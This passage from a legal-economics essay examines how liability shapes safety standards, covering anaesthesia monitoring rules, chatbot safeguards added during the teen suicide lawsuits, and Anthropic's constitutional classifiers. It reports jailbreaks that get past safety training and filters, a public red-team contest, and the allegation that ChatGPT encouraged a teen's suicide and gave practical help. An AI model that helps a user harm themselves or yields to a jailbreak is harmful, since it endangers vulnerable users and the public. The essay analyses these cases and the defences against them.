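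The most detailed record outside Harvard comes from a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts. In 1987 it agreed to give anaesthetists a discount of 15 or 20%, depending on the type of policy, if they followed the ASA standards and used both devices where appropriate. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reported that the insurer had averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen since 1975. Between January 1988 and February 1990 it received two, compared with the roughly 15 expected at the earlier rate.

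The insurer set each specialty's premium as a multiple of what the lowest-risk doctors it covered paid. The multiple for anaesthetists who followed the rules fell three times.

| From July of | Multiple of the lowest rate | Annual premium before the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5.0 | $24,268 |
| 1988 | 4.0 | $20,210 |
| 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 |
| 1990 | 3.0 | $17,219 |

With the 20% discount, the 1990 premium was about $13,800, or 43% below the undiscounted price three years earlier.

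At Harvard, anaesthetists' premiums fell by 33% in 1989 alone and, in Eichhorn's own experience, by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Holzer (1989), writing on behalf of the insurer in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, reported that the 33% included a cut for every specialty, so part of the fall was not specific to anaesthesia. Premium multiples are better evidence because they compare anaesthetists with other doctors. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reported that Harvard's multiple had dropped from 5.0 to 3.0, and that of St. Paul, a national insurer, from 5.0 to 3.5.

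Pierce also found that anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of malpractice claims and 11% of their cost in a national study from the 1970s. At St. Paul in 1989, it still accounted for 3.5% of claims but only 3.6% of the cost. Comparing one insurer with a whole industry is rough, but the figures suggest that patients were suing about as often over less serious injuries.

The improvement lasted. The APSF Newsletter (2001) reported fewer claims for death and brain damage in the 1990s than in earlier decades. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Medical Economics, reported that anaesthetists were paying less for insurance in 2005 than 20 years before, after adjusting for inflation.

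### Did the monitors prevent the accidents?

Nobody ran a randomised trial of the standards. Eichhorn argues that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients and an unethical control group without monitoring. The evidence therefore comes from comparing accidents and claims before and after the standards were adopted, during years when much else changed. Pierce lists better training, better-qualified anaesthetists and better-organised departments as other possible causes of the improvement. In *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* in 1986, an official at St. Paul reported that claims were already becoming less frequent, before the rules could have had much effect.

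Several of the people who reported the success had also promoted the rules. Eichhorn helped write both versions, and Pierce had proposed the ASA committee. Holzer, the insurer's representative, admitted that he was crediting the safety campaign "without benefit of scientific analysis". Doctors in Massachusetts also chose whether to join the programme, so the most careful ones may have signed up first. That could explain why none of the six oxygen claims in the second half of 1987 involved a participant.

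Randomised trials of oximetry by itself have had disappointing results. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients, most of them from a single Danish trial. In that trial, staff with oximeters detected low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients, against 0.4% for staff without them, and responded by giving more oxygen. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had complications afterwards, compared with 9.4% of the others, and about 1% of each group died in hospital. Anaesthesia may have contributed to three deaths among the monitored patients and four among the others.

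Seven deaths are too few to show whether oximeters prevent the rare disasters that led to the largest claims. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports the Danish team's estimate that a trial would need about a million patients to detect a 25% fall in such deaths. The trial also took place in well-staffed hospitals. Pedersen and colleagues concede that they do not know whether oximetry protects patients from a negligent anaesthetist, which was much of the purpose of the American standards.

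Premiums could have fallen even if accidents had not. A doctor who can show that he followed his profession's written rules is harder to sue, so some of the savings may reflect a better legal defence. That explains less convincingly why oxygen claims in Massachusetts nearly disappeared, because families of brain-damaged patients would probably still have filed some if the accidents had continued. Most likely, continuous monitoring prevented many catastrophes, though it is uncertain how much oximeters contributed.

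Doctors were willing to adopt the rules without an answer to this question. The Massachusetts insurer offered its first discount before it had any results, so the discount is good evidence of what doctors stood to gain, but little evidence that the rules improved safety.

### Why doctors bound themselves

Careful anaesthetists paid for accidents through their malpractice premiums, although the standard-raising argument assumes that careful parties do not pay. These premiums reflected claims against the whole specialty, so a doctor who had never injured anyone could still owe five times the lowest rate. Much of this money went to victims of colleagues' carelessness. Their injuries were not strictly residual harm, meaning harm that occurs despite due care, but preventing them still saved careful doctors money.

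Careful doctors also had reason to fear being blamed for bad luck. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the outcomes of 21 malpractice cases, making permanent injuries temporary and temporary ones permanent. They gave the cases to 112 reviewers, each of whom saw only one version of a case. Reviewers were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. Frederick Cheney, who helped lead the wider research project, concluded that expert witnesses agreed so little about the standard of care that the profession needed guidelines.

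A careful doctor can cite a written standard in reply to a hostile expert. This is not a complete defence, since the ophthalmologists in *Helling v. Carey* relied on their profession's custom and still lost. A written standard also exposes doctors who ignore it to liability. Eichhorn writes that anyone who injured a patient while wilfully departing from the standards was sure to lose in court, and he regarded this as a useful incentive. Writing the rules themselves also let anaesthetists decide what to leave out. Hornbein thought the alternative was control by outsiders trying to cut the cost of health care.

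The shared insurer solved a problem that individual doctors could not. Suppose that 100 doctors share an insurer, and that each can prevent $5,000 of claims a year by spending $1,000 on monitoring. If the insurer divides its savings equally, a doctor who spends the $1,000 alone gets back $50, but if all 100 spend it, each gets back $5,000. Even a doctor who would not buy monitors alone should therefore vote for a rule that requires everyone to buy them.

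The insurer also had the information to write such a rule. Harvard's standards drew on 13 years of the insurer's losses, which covered more accidents than any one department was likely to have seen. The insurer's savings went back to the people who followed the rules. In California, a doctor-owned insurer moved anaesthetists down two premium classes, its medical director wrote in *Anesthesia Applauded; CA Insurance Rates Fall* (1989). Discounts for individual doctors strengthened the incentive, and the one in Massachusetts was worth about $3,400 a year at 1990 rates.

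Monitoring was also cheap compared with the claims. Schepers (1988), in *Preventing Malpractice*, cites 273 claims at St. Paul for cardiac arrests and other catastrophes, which cost an average of $131,459. A hospital can use one monitor on many patients over several years, so the break-even share of residual harm was probably low. This is less certain for oximeters and capnographs, which the ASA committee itself thought very expensive in 1986.

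Anaesthesia is therefore strong evidence against the claim that negligence law makes people hide better precautions or resist a stricter standard. It is weaker evidence about whether negligence law discourages invention, because the Harvard committee did not invent the oximeter or the capnograph, and the companies that sold these devices could expect a stricter standard to bring them customers, as SawStop could.

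### Where the conditions would fail

Competing manufacturers rarely share an insurer that would pass the savings from one company's invention on to all of them. Even a shared insurer might not have helped with table saws, because the safety device would have cost manufacturers more than it saved in claims.

Harm must also lead to claims before an insurer can save money by preventing it. When a healthy patient never wakes from a minor operation, the family knows within hours that something went wrong and soon files a claim. Smokers fell ill decades after their first cigarette and struggled to prove the cause, so even an insurer shared by the cigarette makers would have had few payouts to reduce.

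Publishing a standard can impose costs on people who do not share the savings. *Standards of Care and Capnography*, an article in the APSF Newsletter, discusses whether a standard requiring capnography already existed in November 1987 and includes the Harvard publication in the relevant history. A doctor in another state could thus face arguments based on Harvard's rules without receiving Harvard's premium cuts.

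A profession needs some experience of good practice before it can write it down. Greenberg (2009), in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices*, argues that doctors may avoid a new device because they cannot tell how a court would judge them if a patient came to harm. He found that American courts had hardly addressed the problem, and he suggests stating explicitly what the law requires of early adopters. A subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, which sells medical devices, paid for his research.

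Anaesthetists may not repeat what they did in 1986. Eichhorn thinks the ASA is highly unlikely ever to issue another detailed standard of care, partly because the legal consequences are so great. The ASA now prefers "practice parameters", although some doctors complain that plaintiffs' lawyers treat these as standards too. The early success may have contributed to this caution, because once premiums had fallen, anaesthetists had less to save by preventing further accidents, while a new binding rule could still be used against them.

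## Chatbot safeguards in the suicide lawsuits

AI companies began adding protections for young and distressed users while courts were still deciding whether the companies were liable, whereas anaesthetists tightened their own rules after years of paying for accidents. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

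Both companies later announced safeguards much like those the parents said were missing. A company in that position may fear that a new safeguard will help prove its earlier product was unsafe. Evidence law offers some protection against this, though less in California courts than in federal courts.

### Precautions that OpenAI already had

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help in acting on them. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, lists precautions that the lawyers say a reasonable company would have taken. OpenAI had already used several of them in some form.

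Until May 2024, under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Under new guidelines, it was to offer crisis resources, let users feel heard, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines say OpenAI should have kept the old rule. They read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower.

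ChatGPT also refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which the Raines cite as proof that OpenAI knew how to stop a conversation. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the complaint, no safeguard ever ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The Raines add that OpenAI should have verified users' ages, given parents controls and tested the model more thoroughly.

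Carlos Osorio relied on a competitor's invention to show that a safer saw was feasible, but the Raines rely largely on OpenAI's own tools. The moderation software would most worry a company considering safety research, because a company that had never built it would have had no flags to ignore. The software was also unreliable. It gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam sent, and OpenAI could argue from this that detection did not yet work well enough to act on.

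The dispute over refusals recalls Parchomovsky and Stein's doctor, who risks liability for abandoning a customary method. A flat refusal is simple, but it might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. If OpenAI changed the rule because it expected a supportive reply to help more people, it now faces blame for trying something new. The Raines say OpenAI's real motive was to keep users engaged. They also cite a September 2025 letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell users that it is not human and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line.

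The complaint makes seven claims. Two allege that ChatGPT's design was defective, one under strict liability and one under negligence. Two more allege, on the same two grounds, that OpenAI failed to warn of the product's dangers. The other three concern unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have sued for had he lived.

Under some of these claims, a safeguard can add to a company's liability. One California test for a defective design depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines say a consumer would expect safety features to keep working throughout normal use. They also argue that messages about crisis lines created a false impression of safety. A chatbot that never mentioned a crisis line could not create that impression, although a jury would probably condemn it more readily.

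### A better test as evidence against an older model

OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argued that he had disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

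OpenAI also argued that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had gone through extensive mental-health evaluations before release, according to Times of AI's *OpenAI Denies Allegations That ChatGPT Guided Teen Toward Suicide*.

The Raines criticize that testing using figures OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for safely handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions, although it designed the model for long conversations. They also allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch a day before Google.

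Test conversations may be harder than typical ones, so the lower score does not mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. The score is still damaging to OpenAI, and the Raines have it only because the company built a better test, ran it on an older model and published the result. A developer worried about lawsuits could have tested only the new model.

OpenAI similarly acknowledged, in a post published the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI also said in the post that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, the Daily Journal reported. The Raines added the acknowledgement to their complaint as proof that OpenAI had known about the danger. Liggett's lawyers had feared that the palladium cigarette would be used as the same kind of admission.

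### The chatbot as a product

The Raines can win on strict liability only if ChatGPT counts as a product. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered that question for Character.AI on May 21, 2025, when she refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, explains that Conway let Garcia treat the app as a product and pursue Google as the maker of one of its components. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, so the negligence claim could proceed.

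At that stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning before the case settled around the turn of 2026. The parties to a similar suit in Colorado told their judge on January 6, 2026 that they too had agreed in principle to settle. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and is seeking a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

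The Raines' case is still open. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, despite the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a judge took charge of the group. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October. By December 1 the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that day that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

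### What the companies added

Character.AI announced new protections within a day of Garcia's suit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI's post of August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, also outlined improvements the company hoped to make, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. The main safeguards that followed could all feature in later lawsuits.

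| Announced or introduced | Safeguard | Possible argument against its maker | Possible argument against a rival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI: pop-up with a crisis line when a user mentions self-harm | The conversation carried on afterwards | It is cheap and easy to copy |
| September 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls, with alerts about possible distress | They work only if a parent sets them up | Parents could have received a warning |
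| November 2025 | Character.AI: no open-ended chats for under-18s | The age check let a child through | Children did not need access |
| January 2026 | OpenAI: software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | It mistook a child for an adult | A chatbot can screen for age |
| May 2026 | OpenAI: Trusted Contact, which may alert a person the user has chosen | Reviewers saw the danger and sent no alert | Alerts are workable for adults too |

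Some safeguards are stronger evidence than others against rivals that lack them. A crisis-line message costs very little, so a company without one would struggle to defend the omission under the Hand formula. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers is a weaker benchmark because it takes the main product away from them instead of making it safer. As Henderson noted, plaintiffs can usually demand a better design but not the removal of a whole category of product.

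The Raines called the parental controls cosmetic and cited a Washington Post reporter who had bypassed them within minutes. They also said the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, although Claims Journal reported a month later that OpenAI's changes included distress alerts. Trusted Contact goes further, since it covers adults and uses trained human reviewers as well as software. That should make it more useful, but it also means an employee may have read the warning signs before a death.

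### When a later safeguard counts as evidence

The protection that Reynolds's lawyers thought almost worthless comes from the rule on subsequent remedial measures, which in federal courts is Rule of Evidence 407. It bars plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair until its trial was over. An improvement is also weak proof of earlier fault, since even a careful company can learn from an accident.

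Rule 407 has exceptions that let plaintiffs use the improvement for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. If a company told a federal jury that nobody could have built distress alerts in 2024, the plaintiff could show that the company built them in 2025. If the company instead agreed that alerts were possible but said that false alarms made them a bad idea, many judges would exclude evidence of the later alerts. Courts disagree about where to draw this line, so a cautious defendant concedes feasibility.

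California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars the use of later improvements to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but does not mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the plaintiff blamed his accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer had since switched to iron. California's Supreme Court held that jurors could hear about the change because he was suing in strict liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits and bad publicity by leaving a defect in place just to keep an improvement out of one trial. The federal rule has expressly covered product defects since 1997, so federal courts can no longer follow *Ault*.

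Garcia sued in federal court and the Raines in a California court, so different rules applied to similar safeguards. Had Garcia's case gone to trial, Rule 407 would probably have kept her from using the ban on teenagers' chats to prove that the earlier design was defective. The Raines can probably use OpenAI's parental controls to support their strict liability claims, but not their negligence claims. A judge could tell jurors to consider the controls only for the strict liability claims, but that instruction would be hard to follow. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail and OpenAI regains most of its protection from having the controls used as evidence against it.

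Neither rule does much to protect competitors. Federal appeals courts have generally held that Rule 407 does not cover improvements made by non-defendants, because using them as evidence does not punish the company that made them. The reasoning applies equally to California's rule. A family suing another chatbot company could therefore point to OpenAI's safeguards, although a judge might exclude one introduced long after the death as irrelevant to what was reasonable at the time.

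A safeguard that already existed when the harm occurred is not a subsequent measure at all, so anyone may cite it.

| When the harm occurred | Defendant | Federal rule | California rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | The company that introduced it | Barred as proof of fault or defect | Barred for negligence, allowed for strict liability |
| Before the safeguard | A rival without it | Usually not barred | Probably not barred |
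| After the safeguard | Either company | Not barred | Not barred |

When a company improves its product, the law protects it against claims over past accidents, though only partly in California. The improvement can still raise the standard for the company's rivals, and for the company itself when it is sued over later accidents, as the standard-raising argument predicts. Some legal scholars would strengthen this effect by penalising firms that fail to use a rival's precaution.

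The rules exclude evidence of safety measures taken after an injury, but courts often decline to extend them to a company's investigations or its public account of what went wrong. A jury could therefore hear about OpenAI's post on long conversations and its new test scores for GPT-4o, but not about the parental controls. A company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would improve its safeguards but publish little about why they had needed improving.

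A newer claim could make safeguards riskier for the companies that offer them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges "negligent undertaking" as well as the usual product claims. Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect another person must do so with reasonable care, and may be liable if the other person relies on the protection and it fails. If a court applied this to distress alerts, it could hold a company liable for a missed alert, while a rival that had never offered alerts could avoid this claim. The rival would still face claims that its chatbot was unsafe without them.

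### Safeguards under the threat of lawsuits

The response to recent wrongful-death suits suggests that fear of liability does not simply suppress safeguards. Character.AI and OpenAI announced new ones within days or weeks of being sued, and OpenAI did so in a state where plaintiffs can use some of them as evidence. The court in *Ault* expected mass producers to behave this way.

The size of a company's future business helps explain why. Suppose a company faces 33 suits that would each cost it $10 million if it lost, and a new safeguard raises the company's chance of losing each one from 40% to 50%. Its expected bill for past harm rises by $33 million. If a future suit would cost $5 million on average, the safeguard would have to prevent seven of them to offset that increase, ignoring the cost of the safeguard itself.

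A growing company has more future suits to prevent. The families' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put them at more than 900 million in February 2026. Liggett, whose sales were shrinking, had fewer future suits to prevent.

The timing does not prove that liability produced the safeguards. The suits attracted enormous publicity, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies over the harm that chatbots might do to children. Companies also have a reason to reassure parents, who are potential customers and can keep their children off an app. That reason would be missing if the victims were strangers, as they often are when somebody misuses AI as a weapon. Some of the improvement came before the Raines sued, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 nearly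 three weeks earlier. But Garcia's case had been running for almost ten months when GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI had already had a warning.

The events also don't test negligence on its own, because both families sued in strict liability as well. Parental controls, crisis-line messages and age checks were already familiar from other products, so adding them to a chatbot was mostly a matter of adopting known precautions, which negligence is supposed to be good at encouraging. Detecting distress that builds up over weeks of conversation is closer to a research problem, and the lawsuits offer much less evidence about how liability affects that work.

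Safeguards have drawbacks that would discourage companies from using them under any liability rule. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that restrictions meant to protect vulnerable people had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and would relax the restrictions in most cases. Much of a chatbot safeguard's burden in the Hand formula is this lost usefulness, which is harder for a court to measure than the price of a saw brake.

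The public record also over-represents safeguards that companies released. Outsiders cannot see a safeguard that a company considered and dropped on a lawyer's advice, and they took about ten years to learn of Liggett's cigarette. If any of the 33 cases against OpenAI reach trial, internal documents may show whether its lawyers discouraged a safeguard or test that its engineers wanted.

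## A published safeguard against AI misuse and its falling cost

Constitutional classifiers are filters meant to stop an AI model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developing them took original research, whereas most of the safeguards that chatbot companies added during the suicide lawsuits were already familiar from other products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in early 2025. That version added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, while a version published in January 2026 adds about 1%. The method was arguably too expensive at first for a court to require, but the lower cost may mean that a careful developer now has to use it.

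### What the filters do

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get past this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's filters are separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model uses the rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the filters on these examples. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

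In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first had people attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unusable in a commercial service.

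Anthropic then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system, and after five days one team found a universal jailbreak, according to an update to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

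Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the cost and the refusals had limited the practical use of the first system. They cut the cost by checking conversations in two stages. First, a very simple filter called a probe checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content as the model writes an answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already done most of the computation. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a more expensive filter, which checks the request and the answer together.

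Anthropic tried this system on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. It needed only 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of filters had used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Opus takes more computing to run than the model in the 2025 test, so any filter adds a smaller percentage, but 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead also comes to just under 1%.

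The cheaper system seems to protect at least as well. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the earlier rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could be luck. The evidence for better protection is much weaker than the evidence for lower cost.

### Applying the Hand formula

Suppose an AI service spends $1 billion a year on computing, and the filters would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm. Both figures are invented, but Anthropic measured the overheads and refusal rates itself.

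| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost (measured) | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic (measured) | Up 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of traffic |
| Yearly cost to the service (invented example) | $237 million | $10 million |
| Yearly harm prevented (invented example) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Does the Hand formula require the filters? | No | Yes |

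The answer changes when the overhead falls below 5%. Anthropic also built an intermediate two-stage version without a probe, which used 27.8% as much computing as the previous generation. If the previous generation cost this service $237 million, the intermediate version would have cost about $66 million and narrowly failed the test.

Wrongful refusals also add to the burden. If the service handles a billion requests a year, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals. Even if every one were a mistake, each would have to cost more than $80 to bring the total burden of the 2026 filters up to $50 million. The burden is heavier than average for scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that the filters increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did.

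The overhead also leaves out the cost of developing the filters. A developer has to write the rules, generate the examples and pay people to attack the system. Anthropic can spread these costs over a large business, but for a small developer they might exceed the computing bill.

The expected harm is the hardest figure to estimate, because an attack with such weapons would be rare and disastrous. Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical catastrophe that causes $200 billion in damage. In that case, the formula would require the 2025 filters only if they reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 840. The 2026 filters would have to reduce it by only 1 in 20,000. No expert could measure either reduction with much confidence, but a plaintiff would have far less to prove about the cheaper 2026 filters.

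### A cheaper method binds rivals more firmly

After the 2025 paper, a developer without such filters could admit that they worked and still argue that they cost too much. The 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removes most of that defence. It also explains how to reduce the cost, so a rival can't easily claim that only Anthropic could afford the filters. An expert witness could easily find the paper in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

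The cheaper method affects developers differently depending on what they were doing before. In the invented example, a service that was already voluntarily running the 2025 filters saves $227 million a year by switching. A service that ran no filters was meeting the negligence standard at no cost, and now has to spend $10 million to meet it. Negligence law therefore does little to discourage a company from cutting the cost of a safeguard it already intends to use.

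The negligence standard may discourage research more when the company would prefer not to use the resulting safeguard. Courts will not require an expensive method when the company first publishes it, but other researchers can improve on it, and within a year it may be cheap enough for courts to require.

Anthropic published the inexpensive version, which a company trying to raise its competitors' costs would have kept secret. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details to protect the system's security, but Cunningham and colleagues explained how they trained the probe and combined its results with those of the larger filter. Their explanation makes it cheaper for competitors to catch up.

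### Other developers and the reasons for publishing

OpenAI uses a comparable two-stage system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast filter first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a more expensive filter then examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage is narrower and checks for attempts to get harmful answers.

Similar work is under way for Google's Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research by Cunningham and others showing that a probe backed by a larger filter performs almost as well as the larger filter alone and costs little more than the probe. Anthropic published research on reusing a model's own calculations in this way in 2025. So the technique seems to be spreading through publication, without a licence or a court ruling.

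Anthropic said it developed the filters so that it could release more capable models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, it may do so only if it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and jailbreaks could defeat its other protections. It said it opened the demonstration to the public to test the system under realistic conditions and collect data for improving it. The company also used the announcement to recruit researchers.

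None of these reasons involves liability, although a company worried about lawsuits might not say so. They show that an inventor can gain a large reward besides lower damages. If better filters let Anthropic sell a more powerful model sooner, the revenue could easily exceed the cost of the research. This incentive depends on Anthropic following its own policy, because a developer that would have released the model without better filters gains no such revenue from them.

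### Would a court require the filters?

*The T.J. Hooper* allows courts to require a safeguard that most of an industry has not adopted, but legal scholars disagree about whether courts would require this of AI developers.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to consider only well-established alignment techniques and safety practices. He compares an AI developer with a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether a lighter car would have met the driver's needs. Similarly, if a developer carries out all the standard training and testing before releasing a model, and somebody then jailbreaks it to run an enormous internet scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability. He thinks this would be so even if its engineers had known that the protections were unlikely to hold. On his view,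 courts would not find other developers negligent for lacking a filter that only one developer used.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that courts would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if few people used it. But he accepts Hand's point that following industry standards is no defence when the whole industry takes too little care.

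Choi's larger doubt is whether AI development has settled methods that a court could enforce. Experts have argued for years about what counts as reasonable software development, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. In its main framework for managing AI risks, the US government acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Choi is still somewhat optimistic, because commercial AI systems rely on similar techniques and relatively few people build them.

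If no consensus emerges, he thinks it may be better for courts to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they have traditionally judged doctors. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought meets that standard. Under such a rule, a developer that relied on safety training alone might defend itself by showing that a respectable part of the field did the same. Anthropic's papers would then put much less pressure on its rivals.

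Ramakrishnan believes that negligence can cover more than Weil expects, including the decision to release a model at all. He thinks society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, even for some trips that are hard to justify, but does not similarly tolerate the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously. A jury that agreed could find a developer negligent for releasing a model without enough protection, and would not have to decide that Anthropic's filters were the standard.

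He also gives an example closer to a filter, in which a chatbot supplies information that a user relies on to commit suicide. He thinks the developer should not be immune if it had failed to install "readily available monitoring arrangements" that would have detected the user's distress. A plaintiff could argue that weapons filters are readily available too, now that Anthropic has published a method and OpenAI uses something similar.

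However, Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to limit developers' liability when criminals misuse a model, so that developers do not withhold useful capabilities. He rejects the idea that they should never be liable for misuse. Courts have sometimes required people to guard against crimes by others. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill. Such a duty is less obvious for an AI model that answers questions from millions of customers, since most of them have legitimate reasons to ask.

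Weil's prediction looks strongest for harm in 2025, when the published filters were new and expensive. It becomes weaker as more developers adopt filters and the cost falls. A court today could reasonably let a jury decide whether a large developer was careless to offer a highly capable model with no weapons filter. The court would be much less likely to require a particular design, such as a probe.

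### Why alignment techniques make poor benchmarks

An alignment technique changes the model itself, whereas a filter is a safeguard placed around it. In one such technique, people rate a model's answers, and the developer then trains it to give answers more like the ones they preferred. Developers use this kind of training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a better method could prevent much harm. But a plaintiff would have more trouble than with a filter proving that a careful developer should have used it.

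The benefit is hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of their human testers' prompts on several versions of Claude. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, the version with training to about 14%, and the version with both training and filters to 0.5%. The testers had written their prompts to defeat a model that already had safety training, so the small difference between the first two versions is poor evidence of how many simpler requests the training stops. Two experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same technique by choosing different prompts.

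The burden is no easier to calculate. A filter's cost appears on the computing bill, and its wrongful refusals are fairly easy to count. But training can change how a model answers any question, so a court would also have to consider whether the technique made the model worse at medicine, programming or ordinary conversation.

A technique that works on one model may also work less well on another. In 2025 Anthropic built filters from one Claude model and used them to guard a different one, which suggests a rival could do something similar. But an expert might have to retrain a rival's model to show that a new training method would have made it safer, and few plaintiffs could afford that even if the rival gave them access.

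Anthropic's cheaper filters share some of this problem, because the probe relies on the internal calculations of the model it guards. Each developer has to train its own probe, and a company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't see those calculations. Courts might therefore require probes from the companies that build models but not from the many businesses that use them.

Causation is the last difficulty. If a developer kept a record of a dangerous conversation, an expert could run it through a filter to see whether the filter would have blocked it. The result would give the jury something definite to consider, though it would not be conclusive, since the user might have tried again or found the information elsewhere. There is no equally simple test for training, because a model trained differently would have answered differently from the start, and the user would have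 responded differently in turn.

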